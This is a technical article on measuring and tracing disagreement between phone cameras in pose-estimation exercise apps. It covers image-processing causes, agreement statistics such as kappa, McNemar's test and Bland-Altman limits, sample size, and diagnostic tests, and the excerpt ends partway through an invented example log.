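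A frame rate that works for counting repetitions may be too low for checking their depth. *PushupBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models count exercises, puts the minimum for counting at two frames per repetition. Raising the frame rate from 1 to 5 frames per second increased R², a measure of how closely the counts matched the true ones, from 0.61 to 0.82 (1 is perfect). But two frames can show that someone went down and came up without showing the lowest point.

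Measurements of movement show the same dependence on the task. Emmerson, Needham and colleagues (2026), in *The compromise between accuracy and computational cost*, filmed 15 tennis players with eight cameras at 200 frames per second, then repeated their calculations with less data. Reducing the rate to 50 frames per second changed the estimated work done to move the body's centre of mass by only 1.4%. Reducing the picture to a quarter of its width and height changed the estimate by about 640%, because the players were then only about 30 pixels tall in the most distant cameras.

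That estimate adds up movement over as much as 30 seconds, so missing one extreme position hardly affects it. Joint angles are more sensitive to such a miss. Hardy, Fertray and colleagues tested rates of 60, 30 and 15 frames per second in *Robustness of markerless biomechanical analysis using pose2sim*. According to Emmerson and colleagues, joint-angle errors increased most when the rate dropped from 30 to 15.

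### Decoding, resizing and arithmetic

Even an identical file can reach the model as slightly different pixels. To decode a JPEG, software reverses a mathematical transform, and some libraries use a faster approximation. The software then resizes the picture to suit the model, which means estimating brightness at points between the original pixels. *SysNoise* (2023) measures the accuracy lost when these steps differ between training and use. The table gives the loss in percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs:

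| Change | MCUNet (very small) | MobileNetV2 (small) | ResNet-50 (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder, average | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Resizing method, average | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Colour conversion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All changes together | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Smaller networks generally lost more accuracy, which is a problem on phones, where developers use small networks for speed. Two resizing methods can differ even when they share a name. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures resized with the "bilinear" method in Pillow, an image library, classified 76.6% of the test pictures correctly when Pillow also resized those, and 75.3% when they were resized with the "bilinear" method in OpenCV, another library.

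Reducing numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits on its own changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points for any of the networks, so a difference between two phones' processors is unlikely to explain a large gap in their verdicts.

Tasks that involve locating something were sensitive to different changes. Changing the decoder had almost no effect on object detectors. But changing how one widely used detector rounded sizes inside the network lowered its score by 3.1 points, and changing how it calculated the final box coordinates lowered it by 2.4. A pose estimator also outputs positions, so it may be similarly sensitive to rounding. If a thigh is 50 pixels long, moving the knee keypoint by one pixel can change the thigh's direction by about 1 degree.

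### Five phones and one classifier

Research on differences between phones began with an experiment by Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), reported in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a curtained room. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and apps on the phones photographed each picture from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 classifier, with fixed weights, then labelled all 68,125 photographs.

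Its accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. To find out whether the phones succeeded on the same pictures, the researchers introduced a measure called *instability*:

instability = images that at least one device gets right and at least one gets wrong / all images

Instability was between 14% and 17%. Given the accuracy figures, about a fifth of the images that any phone classified correctly were misclassified on at least one other phone. A developer comparing only the accuracy scores would have missed this.

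Instability depends on the number of devices, because each additional phone is another chance for a different answer. If one or four of the five phones classify an image correctly, 40% of the pairs are split, with one phone right and the other wrong. If two or three do, 60% are split. An instability of 14% to 17% across five phones therefore means that an average pair is split on roughly 6% to 10% of images. With two cameras and only two possible verdicts, accept and reject, instability equals the disagreement rate, since one of two conflicting verdicts must be right.

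Some instability occurs even with a single phone. The Galaxy S10 took two photographs of a water bottle a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the classifier labeled one a water bottle and the other a bubble. Repeat photographs from one phone produced much less instability than photographs from different phones. On most unstable images, the classifier's confidence scores were low for both right and wrong answers, as expected for scores close to a threshold.

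Cidon and colleagues then tested possible causes separately:

| What varied | Photographs used | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | Raw files from the iPhone and Samsung | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | Raw files from the iPhone and Samsung | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Raw converter (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | Raw files from the iPhone and Samsung | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |
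| Processor and operating system | The same stored files on five other phones | Not reported | 0.64% |

The two raw converters stood in for two phones' ISPs, because the researchers couldn't get full access to the ISP on any phone. In the last test, Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced the same results as each other, but these differed slightly from the results on Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The two groups had decoded the JPEG files into different pixels. The instability disappeared when the researchers used PNG files, which don't require JPEG decoding.

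These figures add up to 32%, about twice the instability of the original experiment, so they can't be shares of it. An image near the threshold may change its label in several of the tests and so be counted more than once. The file formats also differ in how strongly they compress, so the first two tests overlap. The tests compared two to five versions of each image, and the last test used different photographs and phones.

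Cidon and colleagues conclude that phones' image processing explains most of the instability, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. When they converted raw files from the iPhone and Samsung with the same software, instability between the two phones fell by an average of only 11.5%. The phones may already have partly processed the raw files, as the researchers point out, but lenses, sensors and random noise could also account for much of the remaining instability.

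The experiment photographed a flat, bright, still screen, so it also didn't test most of what makes filming a person difficult, such as motion blur, focus at different depths, stabilisation, line-by-line readout and dropped frames. The researchers name lenses and lighting as subjects for future work. The classifier was wrong more than a third of the time, so many images may have been near a threshold, and a more accurate model could be more stable. The 14% to 17% figure is good evidence that phones can disagree, but not of how often they will disagree about squats.

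### Newer cameras and heavier processing

Later tests confirm that small differences between pictures still matter. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed real objects instead of a screen, using one Canon camera and hundreds of combinations of settings. Many of the combinations produced equally bright, almost identical pictures. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of scenes. A model counted as inconsistent only if the standard deviation of its scores on matching pictures exceeded their average. This criterion is strict. When answers are simply right or wrong, a model meets it only by being wrong more often than right, so a model that got 60% of the matching pictures right would not count as inconsistent.

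Phones also leave recognisable traces in their pictures. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) describes a program that used JPEG traces to identify, with 90% accuracy, which of four phones had taken a picture. It separated the two Android phones perfectly but attributed 40% of the iPhone 17 Pro's pictures to an iPhone 13 Pro Max.

General-purpose vision models pick up some of these traces even when their task is unrelated to cameras. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), models had to find a second picture of the same object, taken with a different type of camera, and did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original picture. A posture classifier could make a similar mistake if, for example, most of the faulty squats in its training data came from one phone.

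Phones have also changed since Cidon and colleagues' experiment, and many now use neural networks to merge exposures and remove noise or blur. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested whether such processing makes deepfake detectors mistake real photographs for artificial ones. They found no consistent difference between phones with heavy processing and phones with none. But only 212 of the 675,816 photographs they could date by phone model came from phones released in 2021 or later, too few to settle the question for current phones.

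### Pose estimation across phone models

Direct tests of pose estimation across phone models are scarce, and the literature lacks a study that films the same movements on several phones at once, runs the same pose estimator on every video and compares the verdicts. Oliosi and colleagues used three phone models to film squats and push-ups but didn't analyse them separately. Nicholson, Duane and colleagues (2026), in *The Concurrent Validity and Test–Retest Reliability of a Smartphone-Based Markerless System*, filmed people with two iPhones, but combined both videos into one measurement and compared it with a laboratory system.

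The closest comparison of devices is *Inter-Device Reliability of a Three-Dimensional Markerless Motion Capture System* (Philipp, Cabarkapa and colleagues, 2023). The researchers placed two systems of the same kind side by side and recorded 20 people doing 29 movements. The differences were negligible or small for 95.7% of the 214 measurements. This is encouraging, but two copies of one system should agree better than phones from different makers. The researchers also compared group averages, which can match even when the readings for individual people differ.

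Newer pose estimators haven't filled the gap. *InstantHMR* (2026) presents a network that reconstructs the whole body in real time on a phone, but measures its performance only on Android phones with Qualcomm processors, not on Apple's. *Uni-ISP* (2024) built a synchronised array of five smartphones to study image processing. Filming squats with a similar array, including some close to the required depth, would show how often the verdict on the same squat differs between phones.

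## Measuring disagreement between cameras

To measure disagreement between two cameras, a developer has to film the same performances with both. Videos of one performance shot at the same time by two or more cameras form a *paired recording*. The *disagreement rate* is the share of paired recordings on which two cameras lead to different verdicts. This rate depends heavily on which squats the test includes and how the developer labels and counts them.

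### Setting up the test

The developer should first write down the standard precisely enough for someone without the app to apply it, such as "a knee angle of 90 degrees or less at the lowest point". The test also needs a reference method for deciding whether each squat met the standard, such as marker-based motion capture or trained judges. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which covers medical tests with a positive or negative result, recommends creating the reference independently of the new test's results. The people who label the squats therefore shouldn't see either camera's verdict. They also shouldn't work from camera A's video alone, because a viewpoint that causes errors in the app's verdicts may cause the same errors in their labels and make A look better than B.

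The same guidance warns that a study of only very healthy and very ill people leaves out the difficult cases and makes a test look more accurate than it is. For squats, the difficult cases are those that stop close to 90 degrees. HHS's *Points to Consider for Collection of Data*, another US guide for medical tests, advises choosing positive controls (samples known to be positive) near the cut-off. Besides filming participants' ordinary squats, a developer can ask them to stop at several depths.

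All the cameras should film at once. If someone squats once for camera A and again for camera B, the second squat may really be shallower. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) likewise requires two vision systems to judge exactly the same material when they are compared. The FDA also recommends testing several copies of the final version of a device, following its final instructions, under a range of conditions. For an app, that means using more than one phone of each model and the positions that users choose.

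The test also needs a *repeat baseline*, the disagreement that remains when the camera and its position stay the same. Bland and Altman explain in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986) that a method that gives varying results on the same person is bound to agree poorly with any other method. Nobody can repeat a squat exactly, so a practical way to estimate the baseline is to put two phones of the same model as close together as possible and count how often their verdicts differ. Running one stored video through the app twice measures only the randomness in the software.

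A short calculation shows how to use the baseline. Suppose camera A accepts a particular squat with probability p₁ and camera B with probability p₂, and their random errors are independent. The cameras split with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two copies of A split with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two copies of B with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the average of the two baselines from the disagreement between A and B leaves

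excess disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

averaged over all the squats. If A and B disagree on 15% of squats and their repeat baselines are 4% and 6%, the excess is 10 percentage points. The cameras might always give opposite verdicts on 10% of squats, or their chances of accepting might differ by half on 40% of squats. Two phones side by side may share some of their random errors, which would make the baseline too low and the excess too high.

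### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose camera A is wrong on a share e₁ of performances and camera B on a share e₂. When the only verdicts are accept and reject, the cameras disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × (share on which both are wrong)

Disagreement is lowest, at |e₁ − e₂|, when every mistake on the more accurate camera is also made on the other. It is highest, at e₁ + e₂, when the mistakes don't overlap. If the error rates add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable and the maximum is 2 − e₁ − e₂. Two cameras that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of performances.

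Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove equivalent limits in *The Illusion of Equivalency* for language models before and after compression, which reduces the memory a model needs. If both versions are 60% accurate, they may both be right on as few as 20% of questions or as many as 60%. The experiments concern text, but the limits follow from counting alone and hold for any two classifiers.

A developer can also use the formula without labels. Whenever two cameras disagree, one must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 15% of squats, at least one camera has an error rate of 7.5% or more.

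Low disagreement doesn't prove that either camera is accurate, because both can be wrong about the same squat. Geirhos and colleagues found that even different image-recognition networks were more consistent in which pictures they got wrong than people were.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer films 200 squats with cameras A and B and gets these invented results:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
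|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 150 | 22 | 172 |
| A rejects | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The classifier's verdicts differ between cameras on 30 of the 200 squats, or 15%. If the squats are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%.

The FDA recommends publishing the whole table, because an overall figure can hide poor agreement on one of the verdicts. A accepted 95% of the squats that B accepted (150 of 158), but rejected only 48% of those that B rejected (20 of 42). With A as the comparison instead, agreement is 87% on acceptances and 71% on rejections, so a report has to state which camera it used as the comparison.

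Suppose the labellers then find that 160 of the squats met the standard:

| Verdicts | Met the standard | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 142 | 8 |
| Only A accepts | 12 | 10 |
| Only B accepts | 5 | 3 |
| Both reject | 1 | 19 |

The classifier makes 24 errors on each camera, so its accuracy is 88% on both. But on A it makes 18 false acceptances and 6 false rejections, while on B it makes 11 false acceptances and 13 false rejections. A developer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

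To save time, a developer might label only the 30 squats on which the cameras disagreed. The developer would find 15 mistakes by each camera and estimate each camera's accuracy at 92.5%, missing the nine squats that both cameras judged wrongly. The FDA calls this practice *discrepant resolution* and advises against using it to revise the results. In the FDA's example, doing so raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, and even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the figure. Labelling all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements is a sound way to save work, as long as the calculation weights the sampled squats correctly.

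Some apps also return "unable to judge". Suppose B does so on 10 further squats, all of which A accepts. Dropping them leaves the disagreement rate at 15%, which hides a real difference. The FDA suggests calculating the results twice, once counting such cases as positive and once as negative. Treating them as acceptances gives 14% (30 of 210), and treating them as rejections gives 19% (40 of 210). The higher figure is closer to a user's experience, because the squat count doesn't go up whether the app rejects a squat or is unable to judge it.

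### Cohen's kappa

Two cameras that accept almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the verdicts were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, A accepts 86% of squats and B accepts 79%. If their verdicts were independent, they would match on 70.9% of squats (0.86 × 0.79 + 0.14 × 0.21). The observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.850 − 0.709)/(1 − 0.709), or 0.48.

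Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. All three of these sets of 200 squats have a disagreement rate of 15%:

| Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 22 | 8 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 170 | 15 | 15 | 0 | −0.08 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, in which kappa is negative despite high agreement, while an alternative measure, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement. The low kappa in the last row does reflect a real problem, because the cameras never agree on a rejection. This matters a lot if the app is supposed to catch shallow squats. But the test contains few rejections, and kappa alone can't show whether the cameras are unreliable or the test included too few faulty squats.

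Comparing kappas from different studies is therefore risky. In *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, Biswas (2016) calculates kappa between a medical test and the true condition. The test detects 90% of people with the condition and correctly clears 80% of those without it. The same test has a kappa of 0.40 when 10% of the people tested have the condition and 0.71 when 60% do.

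Kappa also has a second use, which can be confusing. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to whether each answer is right or wrong, and call the result *error consistency*. In the worked example, two independent cameras, each with 88% accuracy, would both be right or both be wrong on 78.9% of squats. The observed figure is 85%, which gives an error consistency of 0.29. The 0.29 measures how far the cameras make mistakes on the same squats, while the 0.48 measures how far their verdicts match.

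Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret this number. When two classifiers are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.29 is what you would expect if one copied the other's result 29% of the time and was right or wrong independently otherwise. When their accuracies differ, the measure can't reach 1. If a classifier is always right on one camera but not on the other, the measure is 0, however accurate the classifier is on the second camera.

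### McNemar's test

Neither the disagreement rate nor kappa shows whether one camera is more lenient. McNemar's test does this using only the split verdicts. If the cameras were equally lenient, the 30 splits should divide roughly evenly. With b squats accepted only by A and c accepted only by B, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 8)² / 30 = 6.5

This gives a p-value of about 0.01, so equally lenient cameras would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. The version in Biswas's paper, which corrects for small counts, gives 5.6, with a p-value of about 0.02. Either way, A is probably more lenient. It accepts 7 percentage points more squats than B, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points. Judging by the labels, this leniency doesn't make A less accurate overall, but it does change the kind of mistakes A makes.

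McNemar's test measures how evenly the disagreements divide between the two directions, so it is a poor measure of how often the cameras disagree. Biswas gives two examples. In the first, two tests disagree on all 37 cases, 19 in one direction and 18 in the other, and the p-value is 1. In the second, they disagree on 35 of 6,535 cases, but 30 are in one direction and 5 in the other, so the difference is statistically significant.

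A result may also fail to reach significance because the test was too small. If only 10 squats get split verdicts and they divide 8 to 2, the exact p-value is 0.11. To claim that two cameras are interchangeable, a developer should set the highest acceptable disagreement rate before the test, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the limit were 20%, the cameras in the example would fail, because the interval reaches 21%.

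### More than two cameras

Like the instability measure of Cidon and colleagues, the share of squats on which any two cameras disagree grows with the number of cameras. If k cameras each accept a squat independently with probability 0.9, the chance of at least one disagreement is

1 − 0.9ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ

That is 18% for two cameras, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten, although no camera has become less reliable. The average disagreement between pairs stays at 18%, so it allows a fair comparison between tests with different numbers of cameras. For a squat that m of the k cameras accept, the share of pairs that disagree is

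2m(k − m) / (k(k − 1))

The developer then averages this share over all the squats.

The average disagreement rate across camera pairs can hide one bad camera. Suppose four cameras always agree, while a fifth differs from them on 20% of squats. Four of the ten pairs then have a disagreement rate of 20%, the other six have a rate of zero, and the average is 8%. A table of all ten pairs would show that every disagreement involves the fifth camera.

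Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two cameras, and Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's comparison of leniency in the same way. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, the kappa paradox affects all measures of this type, so adding cameras doesn't solve it.

### Comparing angles and scores

A verdict omits most of what the app measured. The app accepts the squat whether a camera reads 60 or 85 degrees, even though those readings imply very different depths. If the app stores its angles or scores, the developer should compare those as well as the verdicts.

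The standard method comes from Bland and Altman's 1986 paper. For each squat, subtract B's reading from A's. The average of these differences is the *bias*, and their standard deviation, s, shows how much they vary. The *limits of agreement* are

bias ± 1.96 × s

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should lie between these limits. Suppose that in the 200 squats, A reads 2 degrees lower than B on average and s is 5 degrees. The limits are then −11.8 and +7.8 degrees. A lower knee angle is more likely to pass, so the bias is consistent with the finding that A is more lenient.

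Many researchers report a correlation instead, which can be misleading. Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, but one meter could read about 80 litres per minute lower or 76 higher than the other, which is too much for clinical use. Correlation measures how closely the readings follow any rising straight line, so a camera that reads every angle 15 degrees too high would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. Testing a wider range of squat depths also tends to raise the correlation, even if the cameras agree no better.

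Limits of agreement also have a weakness, because they assume the differences are similar across the whole range. Errors from the camera's viewpoint often vary with posture. If A reads 1 degree low on deep squats and 6 degrees low on shallow ones, a single figure for bias is wrong for both. Bland and Altman recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings, which makes this pattern visible.

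The differences in angle can also help predict the disagreement rate. Two cameras give different verdicts when the threshold lies between their readings. If squats spread evenly around the threshold, then

disagreement rate ≈ average size of the difference × share of squats per degree

With a bias of 2 degrees and an s of 5, the average size of the difference is about 4.3 degrees. If 4% of squats fall within each degree near the threshold, the formula predicts a disagreement rate of 17%, close to the 15% in the example. For users with only 1% of their squats in each of those degrees, it predicts about 4%.

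Manufacturers use a related method called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, a factory takes a random sample of parts of all sizes and has several operators measure each part several times. The analysis separates real differences between parts from differences between operators (*reproducibility*) and between repeated measurements (*repeatability*). In a camera test, squats replace parts and cameras replace operators. The variances add, so if repeated readings have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and differences between cameras have one of 4 degrees, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or 5 degrees.

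*Analysis of repeatability*, in the handbook of the US measurement institute NIST, recommends calculating repeatability separately for each gauge unless all are equally precise. This is good advice for phones, because a cheap one may give noisier readings than an expensive one. The main difficulty is that a squat, unlike a metal part, changes between measurements, so if a camera films someone squatting five times, the variation in its readings includes real differences in depth. Filming the same squat with duplicate phones side by side avoids this problem, as it does for the repeat baseline.

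### How many squats and how many people

A test can show no disagreements even when the true disagreement rate is above zero. If the rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 independent squats is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a test shows no disagreements, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of squats. That limit is about 1% for 300 squats and 10% for 30.

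Precision improves slowly as the test grows. When the disagreement rate is near 15%, a developer needs about 200 independent squats to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, 540 to within 3 and 1,200 to within 2. Kappa is harder to estimate precisely. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

For angles, the uncertainty in each limit of agreement is roughly ±1.96 × s × √(3/n), where n is the number of squats. *A novel method for the remote measurement of trismus in clinical trials*, which tested phone cameras for measuring how far people can open their jaws, planned for 100 observations from 50 people. With n = 100, the uncertainty is ±0.34 × s, or ±1.7 degrees if s is 5 degrees.

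All these figures assume independent squats, but ten squats by one person usually aren't independent, because the person wears the same clothes, has the same body proportions and probably stops at a similar depth each time. Bland and Altman (2007), in *Agreement Between Methods of Measurement with Multiple Observations Per Individual*, warn that treating repeated measurements as independent can make the limits of agreement too narrow. They cite an extreme case in which researchers compared two ways of measuring the heart's output using 2,390 observations from seven patients.

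In their own example, two methods each measured heart function 60 times across 12 people. The differences between the methods had a variance of 0.81 between people and 0.17 within the same person. Ignoring the fact that measurements were repeated hardly changed the limits, because there were only three to seven pairs per person. But more than 80% of the variation came from differences between people, which measuring the same 12 people more times could not average out. If cameras behave similarly, filming ten new people is more useful than filming another hundred squats by the same people.

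A common approximation shows how much information repeated squats lose:

effective number of squats = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of squats per person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. Suppose the 200 squats in the example came from 20 people who did 10 each, and ρ is 0.2. The 200 squats provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones. The interval for the disagreement rate widens from 11%–21% to about 9%–25%, and the p-value from McNemar's test is too small.

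With bootstrapping, the developer doesn't have to guess ρ. A program draws 20 people at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each person's squats. It calculates the disagreement rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Klein and colleagues resample individual trials instead, which would make the interval too narrow for a test with many squats per person.

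### Reporting by margin and by group

No single disagreement rate holds for all users, so a developer should also report results by margin. For manufacturing, the standards organisation ASTM (2022) defines a *gauge performance curve*, which shows the probability that a gauge accepts an object of a given true size. A developer can draw a similar curve for each camera by plotting the share of squats accepted against the knee angle from the reference method. A perfect camera would accept every squat up to 90 degrees and none beyond. A curve that drops at 93 degrees shows a bias towards leniency, and one that slopes gradually from 100% to zero shows scattered readings.

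A table can present the disagreement in a similar way. The 30 split verdicts in the example might divide like this:

| Distance from the threshold | Squats | Split verdicts | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5° | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 5° to 15° | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| More than 15° | 60 | 1 | 2% |

The overall rate of 15% is high partly because the developer included so many borderline squats. If only 15% of real users' squats fall in the first row, 35% in the second and 50% in the third, the expected rate is about 8%. The distances should come from the reference method. If they came from camera A, a squat that A misread as 90 degrees would count as borderline only because of A's error.

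The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for relevant groups of people. Suppose 30 of the 200 squats were by people in loose trousers, and 12 of those (40%) got split verdicts, compared with 18 of the other 170 (11%). Even if we treat the squats as independent, the confidence interval for the loose-trousers group runs from about 25% to 58%. A developer who wants a more precise figure has to recruit more people who wear them.

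Clothing may not be the cause of the difference. If the people in loose trousers happened to stop close to the 90-degree threshold, they would get more split verdicts whatever they wore. Comparing people from both groups who stopped equally far from the threshold would separate the two explanations.

The camera that passes more squats can also differ between groups. Suppose that among tall people, 10 squats pass only on camera A and 2 only on camera B, while among short people the numbers are reversed. Pooling the groups gives 12 squats that pass only on A and 12 that pass only on B, so McNemar's test shows no difference between the cameras, even though each group passes more squats on a different camera.

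## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

To find out why two phones gave different verdicts on the same squat, a developer can change one thing at a time and check whether the verdict changes. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) compared processors this way, running the same model file with the same numerical settings on each so that only the processors' arithmetic could differ.

These seven tests begin with the cheapest, which need no new filming:

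| Test | What a changed verdict shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run one stored video on both phones | Software or processor differences can change the verdict | Whether decoding, resizing, the model or the counting rule is responsible |
| Run the same decoded frames on both phones | Something after decoding can change it | Whether resizing, the model or the counting rule is responsible |
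| Convert one raw capture in two ways | Image processing can change it | Whether the phones' own processing differs in the same way |
| Film one squat with the phones side by side | The phones differ, or chance played a part | Whether the lens, sensor, exposure, processing or software is responsible |
| Exchange the phones' positions | The cause is the place if the verdict stays there, or the phone if the verdict moves with it | Which feature of the place or phone matters |
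| Replace auto exposure with a fixed exposure | The automatic settings contributed | Whether blur, noise or brightness is responsible |
| Change only the light | Lighting can change it | Whether noise, blur, shadows or colour is responsible |

A factor that can reverse a verdict didn't necessarily cause the original disagreement. The developer should undo the change, check that the first verdict returns, and repeat the test on many squats. Squats close to the threshold are the most useful. The developer should compare angles as well as verdicts, since an angle can shift without changing the verdict.

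### Tests on stored recordings

Suppose phone A accepted a squat and phone B rejected it. The developer can run both recordings on both phones. If both phones accept A's recording and reject B's, the cause is in the recordings. If phone A accepts both recordings and phone B rejects both, the cause is in the software or the processor.

Each phone should first process the same file twice, to check that its verdict is repeatable. According to Google's ML Kit guide, the first run will most likely use the main processor, while later runs may also use the graphics processor, which could change the verdict. Restricting the app to the main processor removes that difference between runs.

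If the phones disagree about a stored video, the next step is to decode it once, save the exact pixels and give those to both phones. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard doesn't require every program to decode a file to identical pixels. The developer can check for differences quickly by calculating a hash, a short code that is the same for identical data, from each decoded picture. Cidon and colleagues used hashes to trace the small differences between their phones to JPEG decoding. Hashes don't show how large a difference is, so the developer still has to compare the verdicts.

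When phones classify identical pixels differently, the processor may be the cause. In Shin's tests of an image classifier that used 32-bit numbers, all the processors gave the same answers on all 1,000 pictures. After the classifier was compressed to 8-bit integers, pairs of processors with different arithmetic routines agreed on only 958 to 965 of the pictures, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

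However, *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) found no differences between two ARM processors running the same two 8-bit models. The processors produced identical final outputs on 500 pictures per model, and every intermediate value matched on the 50 pictures examined in detail. The two studies used different software to run the models, which may explain the conflict. A developer with an 8-bit model therefore has to test it on the combination of phone and software it will actually use. Google's Pose Landmarker uses 16-bit numbers, so these results may not apply to it.

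The raw-capture test usually requires a still photograph, because most phones don't record raw video. The person holds the bottom of the squat while the phone takes one raw picture, which two programs then convert. Comparing the results can reveal a change in the knee angle, but a single picture can't test the smoothing or counting.

### Ordinary software faults

Before looking for subtle differences, the developer should save the exact picture that reaches the model and look at it. Manufacturers mount camera sensors at different angles, so apps have to rotate the pictures. According to Google's *CameraX use case rotations*, a picture from an upright Nexus 5X phone needs a 270-degree rotation, while one from an upright Pixel C tablet needs 90 degrees. An app that always rotates pictures by 90 degrees would give the model upside-down pictures on the Nexus.

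Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, measured how much accuracy image classifiers lost when an app prepared the pictures wrongly:

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21% to 39% |
| Wrong scale for brightness values | Up to 20% |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7% to 19% |
| Different resizing method | 1% to 3% |

None of these faults produces an error message. An upside-down person or bluish skin is easy to spot in the saved picture, but a wrong brightness scale may only make the picture look washed out. Object detectors lost at most 4% from swapped colours or the wrong brightness scale. Pose estimators, like detectors, locate things, so their losses may be closer to that figure, but the researchers didn't measure joint positions.

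Mirroring is harder to notice. *Get pose landmarks from camera*, part of chip designer Arm's tutorial on building a plank-scoring app, flips front-camera pictures before pose estimation so that the skeleton matches the preview. Mirroring doesn't change any joint angle, but it makes the left knee look like a right knee. An app that flips the picture on one phone and not on another can therefore check a different leg on each phone during a lunge. To test for this, the user can raise their left arm while the developer checks which wrist keypoint moves.

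A wrong aspect ratio changes the angles themselves. Google's Pose Landmarker reports x as a fraction of the picture's width and y as a fraction of its height, so equal steps in x and y cover different distances unless the picture is square. Arm's *Add scoring logic for the plank pose* calculates joint angles directly from these fractions and the estimated depth. For a 90-degree knee seen side-on, with the thigh and shank sloping equally and no difference in depth, the result is

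2 × arctan(width / height)

In an upright picture of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the knee measures 59 degrees. With the phone on its side, it measures 121. This fault may not show in a plank, because stretching a picture leaves a straight body straight. The developer can avoid it by multiplying x by the width and y by the height before calculating any angle. *A fine-grained attention and geometric correspondence model for musculoskeletal risk classification* (2025) describes this order, with keypoints that have a visibility score below 0.5 discarded first.

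Different model versions can also cause disagreements. Pose Landmarker comes in lite, full and heavy versions, and Google's sample code for Android and the web requests the latest release of the software. Two builds made on different days could therefore contain different releases. The app should record the exact software version and a hash of the model file with every verdict.

Even two conversions of the same trained model can differ. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools. All 34 standard 32-bit conversions preserved every decision. The 8-bit conversions of the image classifiers that kept accuracy within a percentage point of the original still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. One of them corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15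 points. Repeating that conversion with a different set of 256 calibration pictures, which the tool uses to set number ranges, produced a model that disagreed with the first on 3.4% of pictures.

Rane also found that testing on just the 200 pictures on which the original model had been least certain was enough to flag all 40 converted image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. A developer could keep a similar set of borderline squats and test every update on it.

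Dropped frames won't show up in the stored-video test, because Pose Landmarker processes every frame of a stored video. So the live app has to log the time of each frame it processes. The developer can then remove the frames the app dropped from a complete recording and run the classifier on it again. If the verdict changes, the dropped frames were enough to cause the disagreement.

### Finding the first stage that differs

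Logs can also show where in the processing two recordings start to differ. Here is an invented log of one squat filmed by two phones side by side:

| Stage | Phone A | Phone B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames processed | 60 | 59 |
| Distance from the knee keypoint to a knee marked by hand | 2 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Visibility score of the knee | 0.97 | 0.58 |
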